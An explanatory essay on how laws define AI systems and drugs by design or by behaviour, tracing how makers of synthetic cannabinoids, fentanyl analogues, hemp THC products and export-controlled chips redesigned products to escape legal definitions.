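# Defining AI Systems in Law by Design or by Behaviour, and How Developers Escape the Definitions

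## What does a legal definition do, and what can it be based on?

A law that regulates a kind of product needs a *scope definition* that states which products the law covers. Scope definitions for artificial intelligence have proved hard to write because a single AI system can do many jobs and its users keep finding new ones. Drug law has faced a similar problem for much longer, because a chemist can slightly alter a banned molecule and sell the result as a new substance that the existing definition may not cover.

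Suppose a company sells an assistant for drafting emails, fixing code and answering questions, and the software keeps notes on past conversations. One customer, recently divorced, opens it most nights around two in the morning. The assistant brings up the custody hearing the customer mentioned last week and offers comfort until the customer can sleep. Does a law on "AI companions" cover this assistant? This customer uses it as a companion, although the company never set out to make one and most customers don't use it that way.

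The assistant runs on a *general-purpose model*, one that can do many kinds of task and that people use in ways its developer did not specify. The same model may power a coding tool, a tutoring app and a customer-service line. A *companion chatbot* is a conversational AI product that maintains a friend-like, romantic or other personal relationship with its user. Some companies openly sell these products as friends or partners. Statutes define the category in different ways. The legal duties usually fall on the *operator*, the person or company that makes the chatbot available to users, whether or not it trained the model.

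### Naming a feature in place of a harm

Legislators who write a law on AI companions have harms in mind, such as a user coming to depend on the software, or a suicidal teenager getting sympathy from it but no referral to a human being. An inspector cannot detect either harm by examining the product, so the drafters name a feature that an inspector can check and that they expect to accompany the harm. This feature is a *proxy*. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, uses "misspecification" for cases in which the proxy fails to serve the purpose behind it. One of its examples is the rule "no vehicles in the park", which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made famous. Presumably nobody objects to vehicles as such. The rule-makers may have wanted safety, clean air, quiet, or some mixture they could not have spelled out, and "vehicle" is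 the proxy for those aims.

Two papers suggest where a drafter could look for a proxy. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2021) suggests that policy makers drop the term "AI" and name the main sources of risk, which are technical approaches (such as training a system by reward), applications (such as facial recognition) and capabilities (such as the ability to act physically on the world). *You Might Be a Robot* (Casey and Lemley, 2020) argues that laws should "regulate verbs, not nouns", meaning that they should regulate conduct without defining the nature of the thing. Together, these proposals correspond roughly to four tests.

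Under a *purpose test*, whether a law covers a product depends on what its maker designed, intended or marketed it to do. The US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act classifies an article as a drug if its seller intends it to treat or prevent disease. The European Union's AI Act classifies software intended for screening job applicants as high-risk.

A *structure test* depends on how the maker builds the thing. The US Controlled Substances Act, for example, lists many controlled drugs by chemical name. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

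A *capability test* classifies a thing by what it can do, whether or not anyone made it for that. The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 covers substances capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes them. California's 2025 companion chatbot law covers a system only if, among other conditions, it is capable of meeting a user's social needs.

The remaining basis is the *behaviour test*, which relies on what people observe a product doing in use. For example, American officials weigh a substance's actual pattern of abuse when they decide whether to control it. A chatbot law would apply a behaviour test if it covered any product whose conversation records contained sustained romantic exchanges with users.

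Definitions based on a product's purpose or structure are *design-based*, because both are facts about how the product was made. The maker settles these facts before the first sale, and an official can often check them from documents. Definitions based on capability or behaviour are *behavioural* (drug law usually calls them effect-based), because they concern what the product does, which somebody has to establish by running tests or collecting records. Drafters often combine the two kinds. A statute may cover systems "designed to" do something and then list behaviours, and the computing threshold in the executive order was a test of structure used as a proxy for capability.

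The assistant from the opening is classified differently under each test. A purpose test leaves it out, because its maker designed and marketed it for office work. A structure test has trouble distinguishing it from other products, because an app sold as a companion may run on the same model. It easily meets a capability test, but so does nearly any fluent assistant with a memory. Under a behaviour test, the answer depends on whose conversations the official reads. The divorced customer's records look like companionship, while the next customer's look like help with spreadsheets, so the drafter must also decide how many users have to use a product as a companion, and how often, before it counts as one.

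### Too wide, too narrow, and out of date

A proxy can fail its purpose in two ways, which the legal theorist Frederick Schauer used to analyse how rules work. A rule is *over-inclusive* when it covers harmless things outside its purpose, and *under-inclusive* when it leaves out harmful things within its purpose. A single rule can be both. If the park rule exists only to spare visitors from diesel fumes, it is over-inclusive, because many vehicles don't burn diesel. If it exists only to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive, because most loudspeakers are not in vehicles.

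The first American statute on driverless cars, passed by Nevada in 2011, was over-inclusive. As *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts, it defined an autonomous vehicle partly by its use of artificial intelligence, and defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to enable a machine "to duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Commentators soon noticed that automatic collision avoidance, already common in new cars, met this definition. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a narrower one. Other jurisdictions have also defined AI too broadly. Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), collected one hundred legal definitions of AI from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies, and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would cover a sundial or a dollar-store calculator. Another third had no definition.

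The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed because of the opposite error. Congress wanted makers of digital recording equipment to pay royalties on each machine. The Act used a capability test, covering devices able to copy a "digital musical recording", but a *carve-out* (an express exception) excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives from that term. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover it, because the Rio copied its music from a hard drive. The judges recognised that any manufacturer could escape the Act by passing the music through a computer first, but they applied the text as written. The Act was a dead letter less than six years after its passage. A capability test therefore does not by itself prevent loopholes, because a carve-out can defeat it.

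A proxy can also work at first and become less useful over time. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, officials raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994 and 7,000 million in 1996, and it had reached 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then buyers could connect many permitted machines into a cluster that was faster than most supercomputers. The measure no longer tracked anything the government cared about, but it remained in the regulations until 2006.

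A legal definition need not fit perfectly. Weitzel accepts that it will often be imprecise and asks whether a given law should err toward covering too much or too little. For the companion law, the answer depends largely on the duty it imposes. Covering the office assistant does little harm if operators need only show a crisis-line number to users who mention suicide. But if the law bars minors from every covered product, teenagers would lose access to a tool they use for homework.

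### Precise rules and open standards

A drafter who distrusts every proxy can write an open standard, such as "drive safely", and leave its content to be decided later. A rule such as "speed limit 55" is over- and under-inclusive, because some driving above 55 is safe and some below it is dangerous. But drivers can follow the rule and police can enforce it without arguing about what counts as safe.

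*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a judge or agency gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to a particular act. Rules therefore tend to cost more to write, and standards tend to cost more to use, both for the person deciding how to act and for the official who judges the act. When people can find out more cheaply how a rule applies to them, they are also more likely to do what the law requires. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate question, since legislators can write a simple rule or a complex one, and a court can apply a standard in as much detail as it likes.

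For chatbots, "retains information between sessions and sends unprompted messages" would be a rule, and "maintains a personal relationship with the user" would be a standard. Casey and Lemley lean towards the standard. They doubt that a right definition of a robot or an AI exists, and they would have courts decide hard cases one at a time by looking at function. Where a definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and treat it as temporary. On Kaplow's reasoning, every operator must then guess how a court will see a product, and guess again with each update. A rule spares honest firms the guessing, but it also shows other firms exactly what the definition covers, so they can design products that fall outside it.

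### When avoidance pays

*Avoidance* means lawfully arranging a product or business so that a law does not apply to it. *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law* (Weisbach, 1999) describes a clear example from American tax law. The Treasury used to separate corporations, which were taxed at two levels, from partnerships, which were taxed at one, using four factors meant to capture what a corporation is, including centralised management and unlimited life. Business owners could rearrange these factors at will. For example, a firm could lack unlimited life on paper while its members agreed never to dissolve it. The limited liability company gave owners most of the economic advantages of a corporation, and the tax authority still classed it as a partnership. The four factors raised hardly any tax but created a lot of work for lawyers and accountants. The Treasury eventually dropped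 them and left public trading of shares as the main dividing line. That line is harder to avoid, because a business that needs to raise money on a stock exchange would lose that money if it gave up its listing.

Victor Fleischer built a general theory out of such cases. The abstract, which TaxProf Blog (2010) reproduced, describes parties who restructure a deal to cut its regulatory cost "without unduly altering the underlying economics". Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, quotes Fleischer's condition for this to be rational: the regulatory savings must exceed the added transaction costs. For products the condition needs one more term, because a redesign can put buyers off. Let C be what the law's duties would cost the maker, R the cost of changing the named feature, and L the profit lost because some buyers preferred the old version. Avoidance pays when

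R + L < C.

This determines whether a maker will gain by redesigning. Whether the public should mind depends on whether the harm survives the redesign. A definition therefore serves a lawmaker badly if it is based on a feature that is cheap to change, that buyers don't need, and that the harm doesn't depend on.

Something close to this happened with computer chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department required licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker, modified its A100 and H100 chips to fit within the limits and sold them there as the A800 and H800. Chinese buyers could still use them to train advanced AI models, which the department wanted to prevent. A year later the department extended the controls to the new chips and waived the usual thirty-day wait before they took effect. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned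 a chip to stay within the limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

Defining something by its behaviour does not automatically prevent evasion. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 regulated conduct by forbidding states to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit. On the accepted reading, it was never "in orbit", although its effect on the target would have been the same.

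Gaps in the law are common, but companies do not exploit all of them. Pollman attributes this to consequences outside the statute. A firm that games a rule too visibly can lose public approval, which makes its business harder to run. Laws also often come with things the firm wants, such as investors, skilled staff or a large market, and a firm that avoids the law may lose access to them. These consequences belong on the left side of the inequality, and they may be large for a well-known AI company.

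### Avoidance, evasion, lobbying and compliance

Redesign is one of several ways to respond to an unwelcome law. Wu (2003), in *When Code Isn't Law*, treats them as competing investments in reducing the burden of the law. *Evasion* means escaping a law that does apply, by concealment or breach, such as wearing a mask to rob a bank or bribing the police. A chatbot operator would be evading if it deleted conversation logs to keep them from an inspector. Wu uses "avoidance" for both evasion and lawful ways of escaping a law, and takes from the legal scholar Leo Katz the word "avoision" for exploiting the gap between a law's goals and its stated limits. Tax lawyers mostly reserve "avoidance" for what is lawful, which is the simpler usage. A purpose test can be easy to get round. In one of Wu's examples, a pornographer worried about decency laws publishes the photographs in a book alongside earnest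 essays on sex in marriage.

Companies can also lobby to change a legal definition. In the early 1990s, after several well-publicised deaths, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to regulate popular dietary supplements like other drugs, requiring proof of therapeutic value and set dosages. The supplement industry lobbied Congress, which in 1994 classified supplements as a category of food, changing their legal status without any change to the pills. Wu observes that lobbying tends to require a group that can organise and pay, while avoidance needs only a weak point in the law and someone able to exploit it. By this reasoning, a small chatbot company would be more likely to redesign its product, while a large one could afford both to redesign and to lobby.

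Real compliance removes the harmful feature, but it is often hard to tell apart from avoidance. Suppose the companion law covers assistants that remember their users from one conversation to the next, and the company responds by switching the memory off. If the divorced customer had grown dependent because the software seemed to know the whole story, the change removes the cause and the company has really complied. If the customer simply retells the story each night and stays up just as late, the company has avoided the law and the harm continues. The engineers made the same change in both cases, so only evidence about users can settle which it was.

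## How do drug laws define a drug by its structure, and how did makers design around them?

Legislators like structure tests because a laboratory can settle most disputes about which molecule a sample contains. The same precision helps chemists design drugs that stay legal. Over some fifty years, legislators have responded by widening the wording from single drugs to whole classes, and makers have kept finding molecules outside it.

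### Drugs named one at a time

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 controls drugs mainly through five lists, called schedules. Congress can add a drug by statute, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add one by regulation. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Federal Definition of Hemp* (2025). Officials therefore study a drug's effects before they list it, but afterwards those effects hardly matter to its legal status, because a laboratory only has to match the substance to a name on the list.

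A case from Oklahoma shows how a list of banned drugs can miss the one that did the harm. In April 2011 a student ordered a gram of the hallucinogen 2C-E online but received Bromo-DragonFLY, a far more dangerous compound, and sold it to friends for a party. All eight people who took it went to hospital, and two died. Before tests identified the drug, legislators in New York and Pennsylvania introduced bills to ban 2C-E, and Minnesota, where another man had died, passed one. Oklahoma had banned 2C-E in 2008, though few people knew. Nobody added Bromo-DragonFLY to the bills, and *Regulators in Wackyland* (Stackhouse, 2012) reported that it was still on sale.

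Stackhouse's broader complaint is that by the time officials identify and ban a compound, a replacement is available. Congress faced this problem in the 1980s, when a bad batch of a synthetic relative of the painkiller meperidine left several healthy people with symptoms of advanced Parkinson's disease. Officials banned the relatives of meperidine, and new ones replaced them. One response was the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, which covers unlisted drugs based partly on their effects.

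Another response was emergency scheduling. Since 1984 American officials have been able to ban a drug temporarily, without the usual full review, if it poses an imminent hazard to public safety. They must give thirty days' notice, and under current law the order lasts two years and can be extended by one. This is faster, but officials generally still have to find a drug before they can name it. Shops had been selling synthetic cannabis since 2008, and the DEA's first emergency order against it took effect on 1 March 2011.

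### Families of molecules

British law adopted broader definitions much earlier. The schedules of the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 began as lists of names, but since 1977 they have also contained *generic definitions*, each of which covers a chemical family. A generic definition describes a core that the molecules share and lists the kinds of chemical group that may occupy each of certain positions on it. Any molecule that fits is illegal, including molecules that nobody has made yet. The 1977 wording covered MDMA, the drug sold as ecstasy, years before it became popular in Britain, whereas the United States had to ban it by emergency order in 1985.

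The drafter still has to predict which variations matter. A molecule falls outside the definition if it has a chemical group that the drafter left out, or if it has a different core but a similar effect.

### Synthetic cannabinoids, round by round

Synthetic cannabinoids act on the same brain receptors as THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, although many have very different chemical structures. Shops sold dried plant material treated with them as "incense", under names such as Spice and K2. Germany banned several by name in January 2009, including JWH-018. Within about four weeks, chemists there were finding new products that contained JWH-073, a close chemical relative, instead. The short gap suggests that the makers had a substitute ready before the ban.

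Britain used generic definitions from the start, while the United States began by naming five compounds. In July 2012 Congress broadened its approach by naming fifteen compounds and adding five structural families. A molecule in those families was covered only if it also activated the main cannabis receptor. Ten months later the DEA issued an emergency order against three more compounds, all outside the five families.

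| Date in force | Country | What the ban covered | Months since that country's previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2009 | Germany | Several named compounds | First ban |
| 23 December 2009 | UK | Several chemical families | First ban |
| 1 March 2011 | US | Five named compounds | First ban |
| 9 July 2012 | US | Fifteen names and five families | 16 |
| 26 February 2013 | UK | Wider families | 38 |
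| 16 May 2013 | US | Three more names | 10 |
| 10 February 2014 | US | Four more names | 9 |
| 30 January 2015 | US | Three more names | 12 |
| 14 December 2016 | UK | Wider families again | 46 |

The longer gaps between Britain's rounds of bans may partly reflect how long generic definitions stay effective, but they also depend on how fast governments work. Substitutes for the drug families banned in 2009 were on sale well before February 2013, so part of the 38 months between those rounds was drafting time. A generic definition covers more molecules per round, but each round takes longer to write.

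American lawyers have drawn different conclusions from this record. A few US states copied generic wording that Britain's drug advisers had proposed, and Stackhouse judged that these states had failed too. Brisson (2020), in *Ending the Creation of "Legal" Synthetic Drugs*, still argues for structural class bans. Brisson accepts that chemists design around the schedules, but points out that a class ban can cover dozens of drugs at once. It is also cheaper to enforce, because prosecutors don't have to pay experts to dispute whether two molecules are "substantially similar". These positions are compatible, since a class ban can save prosecutors much work even if chemists keep making substitutes.

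The harm also continued. American poison centres received 2,906 reports about synthetic cannabinoids in 2010 and 6,959 in 2011, the year of the emergency order, according to figures Stackhouse collected. The order, which named five compounds, failed to stop the growth. It didn't necessarily backfire, since the products were spreading anyway and doctors were learning to recognise them. In August 2018, after at least five rounds of federal bans, more than seventy people overdosed in a single day in New Haven, Connecticut. Brisson notes that some synthetic cannabinoids are 100 to 800 times as powerful as THC. A drug redesigned to avoid a ban can therefore harm users more than the banned version did.

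In July 2021 China, where much of the manufacturing took place, banned synthetic cannabinoids built on any of seven core structures. That year laboratories elsewhere were already identifying a new group, OXIZIDs, whose core was not one of the seven.

### Whole classes of opioids

Fentanyl is a medical painkiller so strong that tiny amounts can kill. Chemists can vary its molecule in many ways, so in February 2018 the DEA stopped listing the variants one by one and temporarily put the whole class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. Congress repeatedly extended the order, and the HALT Fentanyl Act made the listing permanent in July 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*, 2025).

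The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), usually called the HALT Fentanyl Act, defines a class of substances by how their structure differs from fentanyl's. It lists five kinds of change, each to a particular part of the molecule, and a substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of them. Some of these are very broad, such as replacing a ring with "any monocycle", meaning any other single ring. If, purely for illustration, a chemist could make each change independently in ten ways or leave that part alone, the definition would cover 11⁵ − 1 = 161,050 molecules.

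Under the HALT Act, the attorney general may publish a list of substances that fit the definition, but a molecule missing from the list is still illegal if it fits. A seller therefore has to compare the molecule with the definition, whereas under the 1970 schedules, which list drugs by name, a seller could assume that an unlisted molecule was allowed.

Some evidence suggests that the class ban made the substances it covered less common. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that police encounters with fentanyl-related substances had fallen by nearly 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. The cause is harder to establish, because China also controlled fentanyls as a class in May 2019, and ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal, was taking over the American market. Traffickers who are already breaking the law have little to gain from switching to a molecule the law does not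 yet cover.

Another group of opioids, the nitazenes, began to spread in 2019. Drug companies had studied them in the 1950s but never brought them into medical use. Some are stronger than fentanyl, and they have a different core, so no definition built on fentanyl's structure covers them. Britain banned more than a dozen by name in March 2024, then replaced that approach with a generic definition on 15 January 2025. China controlled nitazenes as a class on 20 July 2025. The timing fits the idea that fentanyl bans pushed makers towards nitazenes, although a shortage of heroin would also have created demand for a strong substitute.

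### Counting new substances

The EU's drugs agency, the EUDA, records each new psychoactive substance when a European country first reports it. The annual count rose from 24 in 2009 to 101 in 2014, then fell to 51 in 2017 and 26 in 2023. It has since risen to 47 in 2024 and 50 in 2025, or about one a week. The agency now monitors 1,050 substances, according to EUDA (2026).

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) also counts how many such substances countries report in a given year, whether or not they are new. Worldwide, it counted 618 in 2021, 87 of them new, and 566 in 2022, 44 of them new. This count can fall when substances disappear from the market, whereas the EUDA's total of 1,050 is mostly cumulative.

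The fall in first reports after 2014 is weak evidence that wider laws worked. Several European countries broadened their bans around then, and China controlled more than a hundred substances in 2015, but these changes overlapped, and there was no comparable market without them. The count of first reports also depends on laboratories looking for new molecules, and a drug found in a single seized packet counts the same as one with thousands of users.

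The bigger difficulty is that an effective ban can raise or lower the count of new substances. The count falls if the ban deters makers, but rises if the ban removes a popular drug and makers replace it with three others. The figures do show that makers kept inventing new substances under every kind of structural definition. Finding out whether the laws reduced harm would require figures on use, poisonings and deaths before and after each ban, ideally from places that adopted it at different times.

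### Hemp and the 0.3 per cent threshold

Drug laws also use thresholds, and the American definition of hemp shows how sellers can design around one. Hemp and marijuana are the same species, *Cannabis sativa*, but the 2018 farm bill separated them by chemistry. It defined hemp as the plant, or anything derived from it, with no more than 0.3 per cent delta-9 THC by dry weight. Delta-9 is the form of THC mainly responsible for marijuana's high. Hemp was no longer a controlled substance, and farmers could grow it.

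The definition of hemp limited the measured amount of only one form of THC, so sellers turned to other compounds. Delta-8 and delta-10 THC also intoxicate people but didn't count towards the limit. Neither did THCA, a compound in the raw flower that turns into THC when heated. The DEA tried to narrow the hemp exception by arguing that it covered only chemicals that occur naturally in the plant, which would exclude a synthetic form called THCO. One federal appeals court had already held that delta-8 products were hemp, and another later held that THCO was hemp too.

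The measure was just as easy to exploit. A limit on concentration lets the permitted dose grow with the product:

maximum delta-9 THC = 0.003 × dry weight.

For a gummy with a dry weight of 4 grams, the limit is 0.003 × 4,000 milligrams, or 12 milligrams. Reed (2026), in *THC ban takes effect in days*, gives 5 milligrams as the content of a gummy sold in petrol stations and convenience stores. A gummy could therefore contain more than twice that amount of delta-9, the molecule Congress had singled out, and still count as hemp. Its maker could meet the limit without new chemistry, by using enough sugar and gelatine to make the gummy heavier.

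Proposals to count all forms of THC failed in the 2023–24 Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Issues for Congress* (2026). Congress rewrote the definition of hemp on 12 November 2025, nearly seven years after the farm bill, in the package that ended a government shutdown. The 0.3 per cent limit now applies to total THC, including THCA. The new definition also excludes products containing cannabinoids (the family of compounds that includes THC) that the plant cannot make, or that it can make but a manufacturer produced outside the plant. A finished product may contain at most 0.4 milligrams of THC and similar cannabinoids per container.

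For the 4-gram gummy in its own wrapper, the maximum falls from 12 milligrams to 0.4. If twenty gummies share a jar, each can have an average of only 0.02 milligrams. Adding sugar no longer raises the limit, because the cap doesn't depend on weight. A seller could still wrap every gummy separately, since the statute defines a container as the innermost packaging, but a customer who wanted 5 milligrams would have to unwrap thirteen. In the inequality for avoidance, the redesign is cheap, but the lost sales would probably be large.

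Congress based the new definition on a product's effects and advertising as well as its chemistry and manufacture. The cap includes cannabinoids that the health secretary determines have "similar effects" to THC or "are marketed to have similar effects", according to PolicyRisk's *§1639o Definitions* (2026), a copy of the statute. A seller can therefore no longer escape the cap merely by finding an intoxicating molecule that is not a form of THC.

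The whole definition was due to take effect on 12 November 2026, but *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban* (Hasse, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a measure on 2 September that moved most of it to 11 December. Only the exclusion of cannabinoids that the plant cannot make began on time. *Federal Ban on Non-Organic Hemp Cannabinoids Takes Effect* (2026), by NORML, a group that campaigns to reform marijuana laws, lists THCO and another compound, HHC, among the excluded compounds. Delta-8 occurs in the plant in small amounts, so products made with it have until 11 December.

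Even under the part in force, sellers have to follow a rule about what the plant can produce without an official list of the cannabinoids known to occur naturally in it. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration ninety days to publish that list, along with guidance on the word "container". The agency was nine months late when Angell (2026) wrote *FDA Is 9 Months Late In Publishing Legally Mandated Hemp Guidance* on 9 November.

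The dispute over the rest continued into December. On 17 November two senators introduced the Hemp Guardrails Act, which would raise the threshold to 1 per cent, set a minimum age of 21 and keep the limits on synthetic cannabinoids. Three days later fourteen Republican senators urged Trump to oppose any further delay. Enforcement is also uncertain. Products that lose their status as hemp become controlled substances, but the Justice Department lacks the resources to prosecute every marijuana offence and has generally left small violations alone. The products that shops stock after 11 December will be the first evidence of whether the rewritten law worked.

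### The cost of a wide class

The hemp cap also affects products that few people would call a drug problem. Some "full-spectrum" oils, which people buy for the non-intoxicating compound CBD, contain traces of THC above 0.4 milligrams per container. Trump asked Congress to fix this in December 2025, a month after signing the law. The ban may also disrupt a Medicare and Medicaid pilot that gives patients access to hemp products with up to 3 milligrams of THC. A trade group, the U.S. Hemp Roundtable, told Reed that the limits would eliminate 95 per cent of the products in its market. The group has a stake in the issue, and its figure doesn't separate the intoxicating products Congress was targeting from the rest.

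Definitions based on chemical families have the same defect. Britain's 2016 definition of synthetic cannabinoids was so broad that its drafters had to exclude several existing medicines by name, including atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, and losartan, which lowers blood pressure. Researchers then found that it still covered many compounds unrelated to cannabis, and the government narrowed it in November 2019.

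The American fentanyl definition has no condition about effects. A molecule with the right structure is in Schedule I even if it does nothing to an opioid receptor, or blocks one, as the overdose antidote naloxone does. Scientists looking for a better antidote might want to study the molecules that block the receptor, but they must first register with the government because those molecules are in Schedule I.

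Supporters of class bans reply that research exemptions deal with this, and the HALT Act includes some. A scientist already registered for Schedule I or II drugs can begin thirty days after sending a notice. If a scientist without a registration applies, the government has forty-five days to register them or start proceedings to refuse. Colleagues at the same institution can work under one registration. Researchers who hold a Schedule I registration and are already studying a drug when it enters Schedule I can continue while they apply to study it.

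These provisions remove much delay, but the fast route is open only to research that one of three federal departments conducts or funds, or that involves a drug the Food and Drug Administration has already cleared for investigation in people. A small company screening molecules with private money usually doesn't qualify. The notice must also give the chemical name and quantity of each substance, which is much easier for a study of one drug than for a search through several hundred.

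An exemption for researchers leaves the molecule itself in Schedule I. The attorney general can move a substance to another schedule or remove it, but someone must first show, for each compound, that it belongs elsewhere. A class ban lets officials skip the study they would have to do before adding a drug to a list of names. A scientist who thinks a banned molecule is harmless or useful must instead produce the evidence for moving or removing it.

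## Did defining drugs by their effects work better?

People buy a drug for its effect, so a chemist who alters the molecule has to preserve the effect to keep customers. A law that bans drugs by their effect should therefore be harder to design around than one that bans specific molecules. The United States, Ireland, Britain and New Zealand have each tried some version of this approach. The American law came first and defined drugs only partly by their effects.

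### The Federal Analogue Act

Under the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, courts treat certain unlisted drugs as if they were in Schedule I. The Act's definition of an "analogue" has three clauses. The first covers a substance whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. The second covers a substance whose stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug. The third covers a substance that a particular person claims or intends to have such an effect.

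Because the last two clauses are joined by "or", a literal reader might think that any one of the three is enough, which could arguably bring in some ordinary stimulants. In practice prosecutors have accepted that they must prove the first clause and at least one of the others. They must also prove that the substance was meant for people to consume. The whole test is then:

similar structure AND (similar effect OR claimed or intended effect) AND intended for human consumption.

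This combines tests of structure, capability and purpose. A seller who defeats any required part is outside the Act.

The structure requirement also means that the Act does not ban drugs by effect alone. JWH-018, one of the first synthetic cannabinoids, affects users much as marijuana does. But Gorsuch (2015) pointed out in *United States of America v. Iqbal Makkar* that the DEA's own published guidance described the molecule as structurally unrelated to THC. A new drug that works like an old one but has an unrelated structure is therefore not an analogue of it, however strong the new drug is.

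### "Not for human consumption"

Many sellers tried to get around the last requirement. In 2011 police in Charlottesville, Virginia, began investigating a video store that sold synthetic stimulants known as "bath salts". According to the Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw, the supplier, Stephen McFadden, marketed the powders to the store's owner under names such as "Speed" and "The New Up" and compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. The labels often used language McFadden had taken from the Act, saying that the product was "not for human consumption" or that it contained no analogues of various controlled drugs.

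Sellers use the label to try to avoid a purpose test through wording alone. A jury still convicted McFadden on all nine counts, because it could also consider how the powders were sold. Other sellers left similar evidence. Brisson describes two shopkeepers who told their staff not to discuss swallowing or smoking the "incense" they sold, but encouraged them to smoke it and report back on the effects.

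The labelled uses were also implausible. Stackhouse notes that synthetic cannabinoids tend to be odourless, which makes them useless as incense, and that the drugs in "bath salts" irritate the skin. Stackhouse still considers the intent requirement easy to exploit.

Congress tightened the statute in 2018. The amended version, in govinfo's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues*, lists evidence that a court may consider, including the marketing, how useful the substance is for its labelled purpose, and the gap between its price and the normal price of the product it is labelled as. The Charlottesville store charged $30 to $70 a gram, far more than an ordinary bath product costs. The statute also now says that a label alone cannot show that a substance was not meant for consumption. A purpose test can therefore work despite false labels if courts may look at conduct, but somebody has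 to collect evidence of that conduct for each seller.

### What the seller must know

McFadden's appeal was instead about what a defendant must know. The trial judge had told the jury that McFadden needed only to have knowingly distributed a substance with effects similar to a controlled drug's, and to have meant people to consume it. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the substance was a controlled one. They can prove either that the defendant knew it was illegal under the drug laws, even without knowing which substance it was, or that the defendant knew the features that make it an analogue, even without knowing that the Act existed.

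Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough. Roberts gave readers a quiz: dextromethorphan and hydrocodone are both cough suppressants, and both have recreational users, so which is controlled? (It is hydrocodone.)

Proving that defendants knew about the features was very hard. Iqbal Makkar and Gaurav Sehgal, the shopkeepers in Brisson's account, ran a convenience store in Oklahoma. When state officers asked about their incense, they offered to have it tested and to stop selling it until the results came back. Federal prosecutors charged them anyway and won convictions, and the men were sentenced to 97 and 84 months, according to CounselStack's *Opinion and Order*. The prosecutors had no evidence that either man knew anything about the incense's chemical structure, but the trial judge let the jury infer that they did because they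 knew the incense had an effect like marijuana's.

Gorsuch, then a federal appeals judge, called this a logical fallacy and overturned the convictions. Aspirin and Tylenol both relieve pain, for example, but most chemists don't put them in the same group. The case went back to the trial judge, who thought there was enough evidence that the men knew of the Act and knew they were selling an analogue, but had to acquit them because the prosecutors had chosen to rely on knowledge of structure. According to Brisson, the judge doubted that the government could ever prove that a distributor had compared one molecule with another. Brisson adds that this would leave only the chemists to prosecute, most of whom work abroad.

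This may overstate the damage, because prosecutors can still prove that a seller knew the product was illegal, and can use circumstantial evidence such as concealment to do so. But it is odd that, under a law about dangerous drugs, a shopkeeper who deliberately avoids learning what is in the packet is harder to convict than one who finds out.

### When chemists disagree

"Substantially similar" has no accepted scientific meaning. Brisson describes two methods that expert witnesses use. One compares the core arrangement of atoms in the two molecules, usually with two-dimensional diagrams. The other considers both structure and effect. Both sides hire chemists, and jurors with no training in chemistry have to choose between them. Even after one court finds that a substance is an analogue, prosecutors must prove it again for each new defendant. One analogue case takes as long as several ordinary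 drug cases, so many analogue cases never reach court.

Defendants have also argued, mostly without success, that the phrase is unconstitutionally vague, because American criminal law must give people fair notice of what is illegal. Stackhouse cites appeals courts that upheld the Act partly because prosecutors must prove that the drug was intended for human consumption. In *McFadden* the Supreme Court relied on the knowledge requirement in a similar way. These requirements make the Act harder to use, but they also help to keep it constitutional. Midpage's *United States v. John Morrison* (2016) summarises a later case in which two sellers of "herbal incense" raised the vagueness argument, lost in the trial court and pleaded guilty. Gorsuch still regarded the question as open, and warned that judges might wade "deeper into an analytical swamp" as new cases arrived.

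### Banning anything with an effect

Ireland dropped the comparison with listed drugs. Its Criminal Justice (Psychoactive Substances) Act, in force from August 2010, covers substances that can stimulate or depress the central nervous system and so cause hallucinations, dependence or a significant change in, for example, thinking, mood or movement. Selling such a substance for human consumption is a crime, whatever its chemical structure.

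Britain followed in May 2016. The *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* covers any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it", unless an exemption applies. A substance has such an effect if it stimulates or depresses the central nervous system and so affects the person's "mental functioning or emotional state". This is a capability test, and California's companion chatbot law also uses the words "capable of". The British wording omits the Irish word "significant", so on its face a very slight effect on someone's mood is enough.

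The definition is deliberately too broad. Exemptions then remove alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already controlled by the older Misuse of Drugs Act. UK Police Law Blog describes a very wide definition with a "similarly wide list of exceptions". Ministers can add exemptions after consulting their scientific advisers.

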